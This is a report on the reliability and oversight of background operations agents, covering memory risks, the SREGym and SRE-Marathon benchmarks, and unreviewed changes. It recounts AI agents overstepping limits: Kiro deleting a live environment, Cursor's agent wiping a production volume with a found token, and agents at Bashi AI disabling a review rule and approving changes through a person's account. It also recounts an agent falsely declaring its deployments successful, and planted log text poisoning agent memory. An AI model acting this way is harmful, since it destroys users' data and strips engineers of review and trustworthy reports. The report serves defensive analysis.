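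A system can avoid some of this by learning only from successes, provided something other than the agent decides what counts as a success. In the deployment experiment, an agent that judged its own work declared success on all 11 applications, but only four worked. When a separate agent wrote the health checks, all 11 applications worked. A memory built from the first agent's claims would have recorded seven failed deployments as procedures to repeat.

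Even a sound health check doesn't prove a diagnosis, since the backup may simply have finished during the rollback.

### Conditions lost in a summary

In another of AWS's examples, an operator can tell the agent to note that a certain test alarm "is flaky during deployments". If a later clean-up merges this with similar notes into "the test alarm is unreliable", the note no longer applies only to deployments. The agent then has a reason to dismiss the alarm when no deployment is running, even though the alarm is probably genuine.

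Reasons can disappear the same way. When an operator discards one of the agent's recommendations, AWS lets her explain why, and the agent uses the explanation to shape later recommendations. If she writes "We can't afford a second server until April," the agent might store only a preference for single servers and still apply it in August.

Any process that shortens text can drop important details. During a long run, an agent summarizes its own work when it nears the limit of what the model can read. Li and colleagues saw agents lose important context at that point. They got better results by keeping the application's structure in a separate file that later attempts could reread. For the same reason, an operator's exceptions are safer in a note that no automatic process rewrites.

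Anthropic lets operators tell its dreaming process which content to preserve unchanged. Anthropic warns that instructions to correct a particular sentence generally have no effect, because the process writes a new set of notes from its sources instead of editing the old ones line by line. An operator who finds a condition missing from the finished notes has to add it back by hand.

### Outsiders' text saved as fact

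The false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs misled one run at a time. If an agent learns from past runs, such an explanation could enter its record of past causes and mislead later runs whose own logs are clean. Deleting the planted log lines would not remove the entry from that record, where it would look like the agent's own conclusion. The agent did discard irrelevant playbooks in the fault experiments, but those experiments included no attacker. They are little evidence that it would reject a planted playbook, because the irrelevant ones accurately described other faults, while an attacker would write one to fit the fault at hand.

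Sharing memory among several agents makes this worse. According to the AWS documentation that Takayama cites, a custom agent starts with no memory stores and can read only those its operator attaches. It can write to attached stores that customers created, but not to those AWS manages. The built-in agents can read every store in the same workspace. Suppose the library adds a custom agent that sorts bug reports and saves what it learns. That agent has no access to production, but the built-in incident agent can read its notes and may have permission to propose a rollback. A stranger's bug report could then influence the incident agent, which never reads bug reports itself.

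The library could prevent this by giving the bug-report agent no store to write to, or by running it in a separate workspace. Switching off the shared store would also work, but then the bug-report agent couldn't use it either.

### Behaviour that changes without a release

When ordinary software starts to behave differently, an engineer can usually find the release or setting that changed. A background agent with memory may handle the same alarm differently in June than in March, even though its model, code, permissions and instructions haven't changed. Even if the library's engineers tested the learning agent thoroughly in March, it has run about 90 times since then, and each run could have altered the text the agent reads before it decides what to do.

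An operator can also add to the agent's memory by typing "remember that" and a sentence into AWS's chat, which can change the agent's behaviour for everyone on the team. Adding the same sentence to the program's code would have required a pull request and a colleague's approval.

Memory can also change what the agent treats as healthy, as recalibration can with Grafana's watchers. AWS advertises that its agent feeds what it learns back into "evolving health baselines". In the playbook system, the agent that repairs faults can't rewrite the health checks. A separate agent produces them, following the operator's definition of a working service, which limits how far a wrong note can spread.

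A harmful note can worsen an agent's work on subjects the note doesn't cover. Datadog added a feature that gave its operations agent more information for investigations. Much of that information was irrelevant, and the agent got worse at unrelated cases, which the company noticed only after widespread misses in its own use. That feature wasn't memory, but memory also adds text to the prompt. sanchitmehta likewise reports that the Microsoft team regularly finds assumptions in its agent's context that quietly limit it.

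Reading all of an agent's notes is impractical. AWS's limits in June allowed 50 stores of 200 notes, each up to 100 KB, or 10,000 notes and about a gigabyte of text. Most companies will have far less, but even 300 notes that change daily are more than two engineers will check. AWS provides a versioned summary of what the agent knows about its environment, and the AWS audit log records who changed a memory through the API. To explain a particular action, an operator also needs to know which notes the agent opened during that run, and which version of each.

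### Controls on what the agent remembers

A note is much easier to judge if it states its source. AWS's record of past causes already lists evidence for each investigation. Each entry in the library should also show whether the claim came from an operator, from the system's measurements or from text that outsiders can write, and whether anybody confirmed it. An investigation that began by reading the note shouldn't count as support for it. Under that rule, the five nights of backup trouble would have counted as a single unconfirmed guess.

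Checking a note against the live system before using it is probably the most valuable control, since it works on stale, mistaken and planted notes if the agent can test the claim. AWS checks its notes on tool use when it writes them, leaving out patterns that the live environment disproves and wording unconfirmed ones cautiously. The playbook system checks its notes during repair, which is better because a note that was correct when written may no longer be.

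Human review makes sense for directives because a team has perhaps a few dozen of them and the agent can't verify them on its own. Since August, AWS has let operators declare memories in CloudFormation templates, so the library's engineers could keep their standing notes in the repository and approve each change through a pull request. Li and colleagues store all of their agent's memory this way. Operators can still bypass the review by changing a declared note through chat, which causes configuration drift because the agent's memory no longer matches the template.

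Saving less also leaves less to check. Takayama's example of a custom agent, which writes a monthly security report, saves recurring problems and decisions to accept a risk. It never saves the month's figures, because it can fetch them again and saved copies would go out of date.

Testing the agent after its memory changes catches a different kind of fault, notes that look reasonable but make the agent worse. Engineers can keep a set of past incidents with known causes and rerun them whenever the notes change substantially, which AWS's replay feature might make easier. Given what happened at Datadog, the set should include incidents unrelated to the changed notes. These reruns will detect only large effects. With 30 incidents and a success rate of 60%, chance alone moves the result up or down by about nine percentage points, so a fall from 18 solved to 16 means very little. Engineers can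 also run a few live investigations twice, once with memory on and once with it off. If the two runs name different causes, a person should look at the notes.

When a note proves wrong, an operator of AWS's agent can read the earlier versions and restore one. This doesn't repair other notes that a learning or dreaming process has since derived from it, so the team also needs a copy of the whole memory from before the error. A Git repository keeps such a copy for every change, and Microsoft's files allow periodic snapshots. Restoring a copy from three weeks ago also discards the correct lessons recorded since then, unless somebody picks them out first. If the agent enlarged a server or rolled back a release because of the bad note, restoring the memory doesn't undo that change.

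## How reliable agents are over continuous operation

In most tests of operations agents, a researcher breaks one thing in a healthy system, tells the agent that there is an incident, and ends the test when the agent submits its answer. The library's agent would instead receive alarms, many of which may be false, as with deployment checks, and would have to decide whether anything is wrong. Two faults may be active at once, so the login page may be slow for one reason and the renewal page for another. Nobody resets the system between runs, so if the agent rolls back a sound release on Monday, Tuesday's run starts from the older version, perhaps with a note in memory that the rollback worked.

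Small error rates add up over many steps. In a Microsoft Research test reported by TechTarget, agents given 20-step document tasks corrupted the documents 25% of the time on average. An error rate of 1.4% per step would produce that figure, since 0.986^20 is about 0.75. An operations agent may accumulate errors more slowly because it can sometimes notice and correct a bad change, but it also takes far more than 20 steps in a week.

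### Results with one fault at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems, ranging from a wrong network port to a failing disk. Most involve a single fault. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to fix the system, with a limit of 30 minutes. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95% of a sample of 100. A program checks whether the system has recovered. Each agent attempted each problem three times.

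Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest diagnosis rate, 72.6%. Stratus, a research agent that can undo a failed fix and try again, had the highest repair rate, 78.5%. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code also had the highest share of attempts with both a correct diagnosis and a working repair, 60.7%. At that rate, an agent would misdiagnose or fail to repair about four of every ten incidents.

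Agents still repaired between 22% and 62% of the faults they misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and model, either because a standard remedy happened to suit the symptom or because they kept trying. A wrong diagnosis does no harm in a test that ends with the repair, but an agent left running may save the wrong cause in its memory.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the problems with background noise, adding two brief, harmless disturbances every five minutes, such as a program that crashes and restarts. Claude Code's combined rate fell from 60.7% to 53.7%, and Stratus's fell from 54.8% to 39.6%. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. In several cases they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

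The agents did worst on 13 problems of kinds missing from earlier tests, such as disk errors and faults that interact. Without noise, Claude Code's combined rate was 28.2% on these problems, compared with 60.8% on problems from the earlier tests. When a disk intermittently failed to return data, the agents blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk. The exact rates are unreliable, because 13 problems give only 39 attempts and Claude Code unexpectedly did better on them with noise than without. But all three agents that used stronger models did worse on these problems than on those from earlier tests. Buyers will probably see scores like these, since the releases of Datadog's Scout 1.0 model and of Devin Oncall, a version of Devin that responds to alarms, both used SREGym.

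### About sixty faults in an hour

In *SRE-Marathon* (September 2026), Tian, Bai and colleagues tested how agents handle faults that keep occurring. They ran three demonstration applications, two web shops and a train-booking system, each with 11 to 41 services and steady traffic from simulated customers. A program introduced faults from a catalogue of 700, in roughly the proportions an earlier study had found among serious incidents at a large cloud provider. Some faults cut network connections or used up a machine's resources. Others were ordinary code changes that passed the service's tests. One such change added a price check that read only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejected everything that cost less than a dollar.

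About sixty faults arrived over an hour, four times as often at the end as at the beginning. No new faults arrived in the next half hour. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the program removed it. On average, about six were active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven.

A new run of the agent started every 120 seconds and could last up to 110 seconds, so a 90-minute test had about 45 runs. Each run was a new process, but it received the full alarm history and a persistent workspace with any files earlier runs had left. The alarms came from 44 fixed rules, and the agent had to work out which alarms belonged together. It had 19 tools for reading telemetry and code, filing reports, and making changes such as a restart, a rollback or a patch.

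The researchers compared ten methods. One was a *runbook*, a fixed table of responses to alarms, which used no language model. The other nine included Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, an open-source operations agent called OpenSRE, and several research designs. Each of the nine ran with two inexpensive language models, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI.

### How the test scores a fault

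For every fault, the scoring program asks three questions and records each answer as 1 for yes or 0 for no:

- *a*: did the agent report an incident that includes at least one alarm from this fault?
- *b*: did it name both the responsible service and the exact cause, such as a particular setting or code change?
- *c*: did one of its actions cure the fault before the program removed it?

A fourth value, *d*, is 1 if the agent attempted anything forbidden during the test, such as reading a stored secret. The score is then:

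score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) ÷ 3

Because the scores are multiplied, an agent gets no credit for naming the cause unless it has also grouped the alarms correctly, and no credit for a repair unless it has done both.

One fault from the tests shows how this works. At minute 62, the program gave the checkout service of a web shop a bad image tag, the label that tells Kubernetes which version to run. Keep-agent, a method that groups alarms by fixed rules and calls a model once per run, put the right alarms together, named the service and the cause, and rolled the service back at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70 and stayed healthy until the program removed the fault at minute 72. All three answers are therefore 1:

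(1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 1) ÷ 3 = 1

Claude Code faced the same type of fault in another shop and also found the right service. But it first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It reached the correct rollback at minute 52, and the program removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect. Because *c* is 0, the score for this fault is at most (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.67.

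An agent could therefore score 66.7 without repairing anything if it grouped and explained every fault. An agent also loses points if it repairs a fault but reports it badly, even though the library's members would be satisfied.

### Many reports and few repairs

Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 had the best score, 41.3, and the runbook came second with 33.5. The table shows selected results, each averaged over the three applications. The column on harm to users shows how many requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the number in a test where nobody intervened. A figure above 100% means that users were worse off than if nobody had acted.

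| Method and model | Faults with alarms grouped | Cause named | Repaired in time | Harm to users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 84.5% | 31.3 |
| Orbit, Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 25.6 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
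| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent completed all three stages for one of 57 faults in one application and for none in the other two, so repair contributed only about 0.2 of its 41.3 points.

The runbook's method helps explain its second place. It opens one incident for each program named in an alarm and looks up the response in a table. It responds to errors and slow pages with a rollback, to an unavailable service by adding a second copy, and to most other alarms with a restart. This method is good enough for sorting alarms but poor at curing faults. Only four of the runbook's 179 actions reached a fault that was later repaired.

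Rules also explain much of Keep-agent's lead. The method listed as RAG uses the same prompt, telemetry and single model call per run, but it leaves the grouping of alarms to the model instead of to rules. RAG scored 23.5 to Keep-agent's 41.3 with Kimi K2.5, and 8.2 to 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. This supports Lebert's advice to keep agents inside deterministic workflows, at least for sorting alarms. The scoring formula exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because all the other points depend on the grouping.

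As faults accumulated, most of the agents reported more but did little more to address the faults. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, went from 3.9 report calls per run to 35.5, while its calls to read telemetry and code rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. Orbit, which the researchers built for this test, went from 13.3 report calls to 152.2 and never changed anything in the system. No method averaged more than 5.3 attempted changes per run in any ten-minute period. Some of the extra reports may be repeats, since every run receives all the earlier alarms again. An engineer who watched only the reports during that hour would have seen the agent's activity rise, but not how few changes it attempted.

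When agents did act, they usually chose the right service but applied the wrong fix. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, 44 of which targeted faults that it never repaired.

Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model left users worse off, on average, than taking no action (above 100%). Orbit changed nothing and should have come out at 100%, but its figure with Kimi K2.5 was 92.8%, so differences of several points may be chance. OpsMem, a diagnosis method, came out at 124.3% after only five actions in three tests, so even larger differences may partly be chance. The clearest case of harm is RAG with Kimi K2.5, at 150.5%. It took 68 actions, 47% of them aimed at services with no active fault. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RAG came out at 93.5%.

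### How far these results apply

The fault rate is far higher than any the library would have. Tian and colleagues chose it to stress the agents, and they say it doesn't represent a typical hour in production. For comparison, the Chinese video company Kuaishou recorded 483 system-related emergency incidents in about six months, or fewer than three a day, across more than 200,000 services.

The agents also had very little time. An agent that runs every two minutes gets about two chances to look at a fault that lasts four minutes, and the methods that grouped many alarms typically took two and a half to three minutes just to report a fault. Even on SREGym's single faults, Codex took 6.3 minutes on average to submit its repair and Claude Code took 11.7, counting attempts that ran out of time as 30 minutes. Many of SRE-Marathon's faults would have disappeared by then, whereas a real fault usually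 stays until somebody fixes it.

The researchers also limited spending to under $8 per test, or at most 18 cents for each of 45 runs. Based on GitHub's experiment, a rough estimate for a background agent in ordinary use was $2 per run. Spending more didn't reliably improve scores within the test, though. Keep-agent's best result cost 72 cents for the whole 90 minutes, while ReAct, Codex and Claude Code each cost more than $4 with the same model and scored much lower.

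Neither model was the most capable available, as the researchers acknowledge, and stronger ones have appeared since. On SREGym's single faults, Stratus had a combined rate of 54.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27.4% with Kimi K2.5, one of the two models in SRE-Marathon. A stronger model would therefore probably raise the SRE-Marathon scores a good deal. The effect on the repair rate is less certain, because a more capable model that thinks for longer could run out of time more often.

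The ranking is also uncertain, because each combination had only one test per application. In one of the shops, ReAct scored 20.1 on the original sequence of faults, but 7.3 and 17.0 on two others. Keep-agent's eight-point lead over the runbook could easily disappear with different faults. The low repair rate is much more certain, since it holds for all 19 combinations and for the additional sequences, where ReAct repaired at most 5.1% of the faults.

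Finally, the test lasts 90 minutes, which is long only compared with a single incident. The persistent workspace lets an early mistake affect later runs, but the test is too short to show what happens when notes go out of date over months or an agent's small changes to a system pile up over a year.

### Reports from companies that use agents

Companies that run diagnostic agents on their own systems report much better results, though for a different task. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's agent, which handles more than 2,000 alarms a day. The system first uses ordinary calculations to trace failing requests from service to service until three suspects remain. Language-model agents then examine those three and write a report for the engineers.

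Engineers took an average of 52 minutes to locate the cause of a failure before KRCA was introduced in October 2025, and 11.8 minutes afterward. KRCA identified both the correct service and the correct type of failure in 82% of the 483 emergency incidents. The time comparison covers two periods with different failures, so other improvements at the company may account for part of the gain. The earlier process was also manual, layer-by-layer inspection, which left plenty of room for any good tool to save time.

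In a fairer comparison on 300 past failures, KRCA ranked the right service first in 88% of cases. The best competing agent, which had the same main model, diagnostic tools and historical records, did so in 57%. As in SRE-Marathon, the model did better when conventional software had already sorted the evidence.

Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, surveyed 1,794 studies. One system in the survey, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in 12 months and cut the time to find the root cause by 25.8%, with 94.6% accuracy. The survey's summaries rely on abstracts, so they don't show how XiHe's developers measured accuracy. Balasubramanian also warns that every production result comes from the operator that built the agent, that none has been independently replicated, and that the results don't share a common test.

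Meta's results are the most useful for judging a background agent because alarms start its agent's investigations, several thousand a month. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Diviner* that the agent found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations they could score and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Incidents that the agent assisted took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. This comparison is observational, and the incidents may also have differed in type, staffing or available monitoring. The reduction was between zero and 10% in groups that had not yet written their own diagnostic procedures for the agent. An operator who switches on a new agent without teaching it about the system should probably expect a reduction closer to that range.

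### Faster diagnosis and poor repair can both be true

In the reports from Kuaishou and Meta, people do the repairs. Suppose an engineer at the library needs 52 minutes to find a fault and 20 minutes to fix it. An agent that cuts the search to 11.8 minutes shortens the incident from 72 minutes to 32, a 56% reduction, without repairing anything. In SRE-Marathon, agents must also make the repair, and they fail at that step.

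The same accuracy can also be useful in advice and harmful in action. Take an agent that is right 45% of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that correct advice saves an engineer 30 minutes and wrong advice wastes 10:

advice only = 0.45 × 30 − 0.55 × 10 = 8 minutes saved per incident

Now let the agent act on its conclusion without approval. A correct action might save 40 minutes, since nobody has to wait for an engineer, while a wrong one, such as rolling back a healthy service, might add an hour:

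acting alone = 0.45 × 40 − 0.55 × 60 = −15 minutes, a loss

Engineers can also use a partly right answer. Diviner gets credit for direction if it narrows the search to the right subsystem, and an engineer can take over from there. But a rollback has to target the right service, because rolling back another service in the same subsystem doesn't fix the problem.

Time accounts for another part of the difference. Diviner takes a median of 7 minutes to produce a first useful hypothesis and about 15 minutes to reach its conclusion. Faults in SRE-Marathon were meant to last no more than 12 minutes, so an agent working at Diviner's pace would usually finish after the fault had ended. Meta gains time by starting the agent on early warning signs, before the symptoms are serious enough to open an incident for engineers. In matched cases, this made the agent's output available a median of about half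 an hour sooner.

Tian and colleagues provide some evidence on time and load together. They ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter tests in which the faults stayed until the end.

| Test | Cause named | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults, which stay | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 faults, which stay | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 faults, 4 to 12 minutes each | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

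An agent that repaired almost nothing in the main test repaired half the faults when there were only five and it had time to try again. The researchers also changed the machines, the software version, the faults and the interval between runs, so the table can't separate the effects of load and time. Extra time alone clearly wasn't enough, since with ten faults the most common outcome, at 56%, was that the agent acted on the faulty service and failed to fix it.

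Every agent in SRE-Marathon had tools to look at the system, act and look again, including the rollback that would have cured the bad image tag, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the poor repairs. An agent with such tools will naturally do better than one that must propose a fix from a description. In one experiment that Balasubramanian summarizes, researchers gave language-model agents access to tools on a live test version of a 5G mobile network, and the average rate of successful remediation rose from 10.9% to 61.1% over 900 trials, though larger models didn't guarantee success.

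Overlapping faults also cause problems in production. Jiang and colleagues attribute KRCA's wrong diagnoses mainly to simultaneous failures and to services that lacked important measurements. Most incidents at the library would come one at a time, so its agent should usually do better than the SRE-Marathon scores suggest. If a bad release coincides with the reminder emails on the first of the month, while the database is already struggling, conditions would be more like SRE-Marathon's. The engineers would also be busiest then, and most tempted to let the agent act alone.

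A team could test an agent on its own service by keeping it in review mode for a few months and recording, for each incident, whether its diagnosis was right and whether its proposed remedy would have worked. The team would need to count overlapping incidents separately, because a good average over quiet weeks could hide poor results on the few nights when several incidents happen at once.

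## How changes reach production without review

Normally at the library, one engineer writes a change, her colleague reads it, and only then do the scripts release it. With an agent involved, a change can reach production without anyone reading it in four ways:

| How the change gets through | Missing check | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes cloud resources directly | A second person's approval before the action | Anyone who reads the audit log or a drift report, or else the users |
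| Software approves a pull request it rates as low-risk | A person's reading of the change | Anyone who rereads a sample of the automatic approvals |
| One agent approves another agent's change | A judgment independent of the model that wrote it | Anyone who compares the approvals with the agents' transcripts |
| A person approves without looking | The examination itself | Often only the person who approved |

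When an agent approves a change using a person's account, or a person approves one without reading it, the repository records an ordinary approval. The change won't appear in a later search for unreviewed changes.

### Direct changes to cloud resources

If the library's agent has permission to resize the database, it can do so with one call to the cloud provider. The call doesn't go through a pull request, so the repository's review rule never applies. Autonomous mode is designed to allow this, but it can also happen by accident when an agent runs with the permissions of an engineer who is allowed to change production without anyone else's approval.

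The best-known example is a 13-hour outage of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times' report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the newspaper, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and in this case the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

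Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one region and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. The newspaper reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

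The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's reply disputes the cause but doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a February column, reports that AWS has since confirmed the deletion. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could delete a live environment, but not why it did. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it also saw the lack of review as part of the problem. Because engineers had started Kiro themselves, the case is evidence about permissions and review, but only indirect evidence about agents triggered by events.

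A person was also using the agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The founder published an account about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held production data, and the deletion, which took nine seconds, also erased the backups stored with it. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of bookings from the past three months.

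Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and agrees with Crane on the main events. Anyone deleting a volume in Railway's control panel had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent through the API took effect immediately. Railway later recovered all the data and added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

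Crane also published the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the agent did run a destructive command despite a written rule against doing so. Nobody had planned to review a production change, because the task concerned a test system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, describes how agents in general can go beyond their task while staying within their permissions, and how they tend to look for another way when blocked.

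No company appears to have publicly reported an outage caused by an operations agent triggered by an alarm or a deployment. The closest documented case is the attack on Cline, though nobody confirmed that the intruder got in through the agent. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that these agents are safe, because they are new, many only give advice, and companies seldom say which tool caused an outage.

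Even when a company investigates AI's role, outsiders may not learn what it found. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. An internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting that discussed it. Amazon told the press that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

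### Cursor's automatic approvals

Ma describes how Cursor handles changes to its own code. When someone opens or adds to a pull request, an agent rates its risk by blast radius, complexity and effect on infrastructure. The agent approves low-risk pull requests itself and assigns up to two reviewers to the rest, based on who has contributed to that code before. It posts a summary of its decisions in Slack and logs them in a database so that the team can audit them and adjust the agent's instructions. A separate agent checks every change for security problems after the merge, when it can take longer without delaying anyone.

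This is a sensible way to save people's attention for the changes that seem to need it, but it depends on an accurate rating. An agent could misjudge the library's rewritten query, for example. The change affects one line on one page and touches no infrastructure files, so an agent could reasonably rate it as low-risk on all three criteria. But the diff doesn't show the production table's size or its lack of an index, so the slow query could go out with the agent's approval.

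Teams are also more likely to hear about risk ratings that are too high than too low. A reviewer assigned to a harmless change notices within minutes and may complain, but the agent assigns no reviewer to a dangerous change it underrates, so the first sign of trouble may be an outage. A team that adjusts the agent's instructions whenever somebody complains will therefore tend to make it more lenient.

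The log can correct this only if someone reads approvals that nobody complained about. Suppose 1% of the automatically approved changes are dangerous and an engineer rereads 20 of them each week:

chance that the sample includes a dangerous change = 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

She would come across one about every five or six weeks, and would still have to recognize it. Over a few months, that is enough to show whether the ratings are too lenient, but most dangerous changes would already be in production. The security agent might not help with the library's slow query either, because it isn't a vulnerability.

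Ma doesn't report how many pull requests the agent approves or how many of those later caused problems. Cursor's example is therefore evidence that a software company finds the arrangement workable, but it doesn't show how often the ratings are wrong.

### Agents that approve other agents' changes

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) is the most detailed account of agents approving agents' changes. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. The paper compares GitHub's records of all 786 pull requests the company merged in twelve weeks with saved transcripts of the agents' work. Agents had a part in at least 657 of the pull requests. Manji directed many of these agents in parallel, so they weren't background agents in the strict sense, but they opened, approved and merged changes through people's accounts.

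From 3 October, every change to the main branch needed passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 merges in the following two weeks met this rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted each one. To an auditor, these would have looked like a technical lead approving a colleague's work. Of the 71 changes, 57 also carried an agent's mark.

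Manji personally decided some of these 71 approvals and left others to agents, but nobody recorded which. The number of merges without a human decision is therefore unknown and may be much smaller than 71. The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but one of the two engineers also used agents to read the changes and draft the reviews.

A second agent provides some checking. An agent had reviewed the code before approving changes through Manji's account, and a separate run told to look for faults can find real ones. But every agent at the company ran on Claude Code, so the reviewer may well have missed the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. For the library's query, a reviewing agent that saw only the diff would have no more information about the size of the table than the agent that wrote the change.

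Agents at Bashi AI also switched off the review rule before October. In one case, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Technical gates can prevent this if the agents don't have permission to change them. According to Manji, GitHub's own AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires, so a team can get approvals from an agent without sharing accounts.

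### Sixty proposals a day

A person can approve a change without examining it simply because there are too many. Suppose a company's background agents propose 60 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to examine:

60 × 10 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

Reviewing all 60 of the library's daily proposals properly, at ten minutes each, would take each of the two engineers five hours a day. If they can spare only one hour each, they could spend two minutes on every proposal, which is enough to read the title and see that the tests passed, or they could review twelve properly and let the other 48 through unreviewed.

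Suppose, purely for illustration, that three of the 60 proposals are harmful, that a ten-minute review catches 80% of harmful changes, and that a two-minute review catches 30%. Two minutes for everything would catch 0.9 harmful changes a day on average. Twelve careful reviews would catch more than that if the twelve included at least 38% of the harmful changes:

0.9 ÷ (3 × 0.8) = 37.5%

Picking twelve at random would include only 20%. A good risk rating could do better, since the 10% of changes rated riskiest at Meta included over 40% of those that caused outages. If the rating is about as good as Meta's, skipping most reviews in this example could be safer than rushing all of them.

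*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues in general terms that a system can be less safe if it asks for approval more often. Someone who gets only five requests can read each one carefully, but by the 300th routine request, a reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve", and may let a malicious action through.

### How carefully people review

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents in August and September. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a risky command or changing production settings, without close review. 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

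Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code weren't clearly better at checking the agents' actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). People who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used them. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers.

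Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

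Yan (2026) measured this more directly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. When a model reviewed the actions instead, it let through about 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

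A third group could set rules in advance but mostly chose to be asked each time. This group saw about 11 requests instead of 18 and still let through about 60% of the excessive actions, mostly by approving them. This counts against the argument that fewer requests lead to better decisions, although even 18 requests are unlikely to tire anyone. Engineers who know a system should also judge its actions better than these participants could.

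Evidence about pull requests from public repositories is easy to misread. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people took part in reviewing only about one in six.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones. People took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. They weren't always evaluating the code, though. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human ones. A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer may read a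 change carefully and merge it without commenting.

When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean reviewers were more careful or the code needed more correction.

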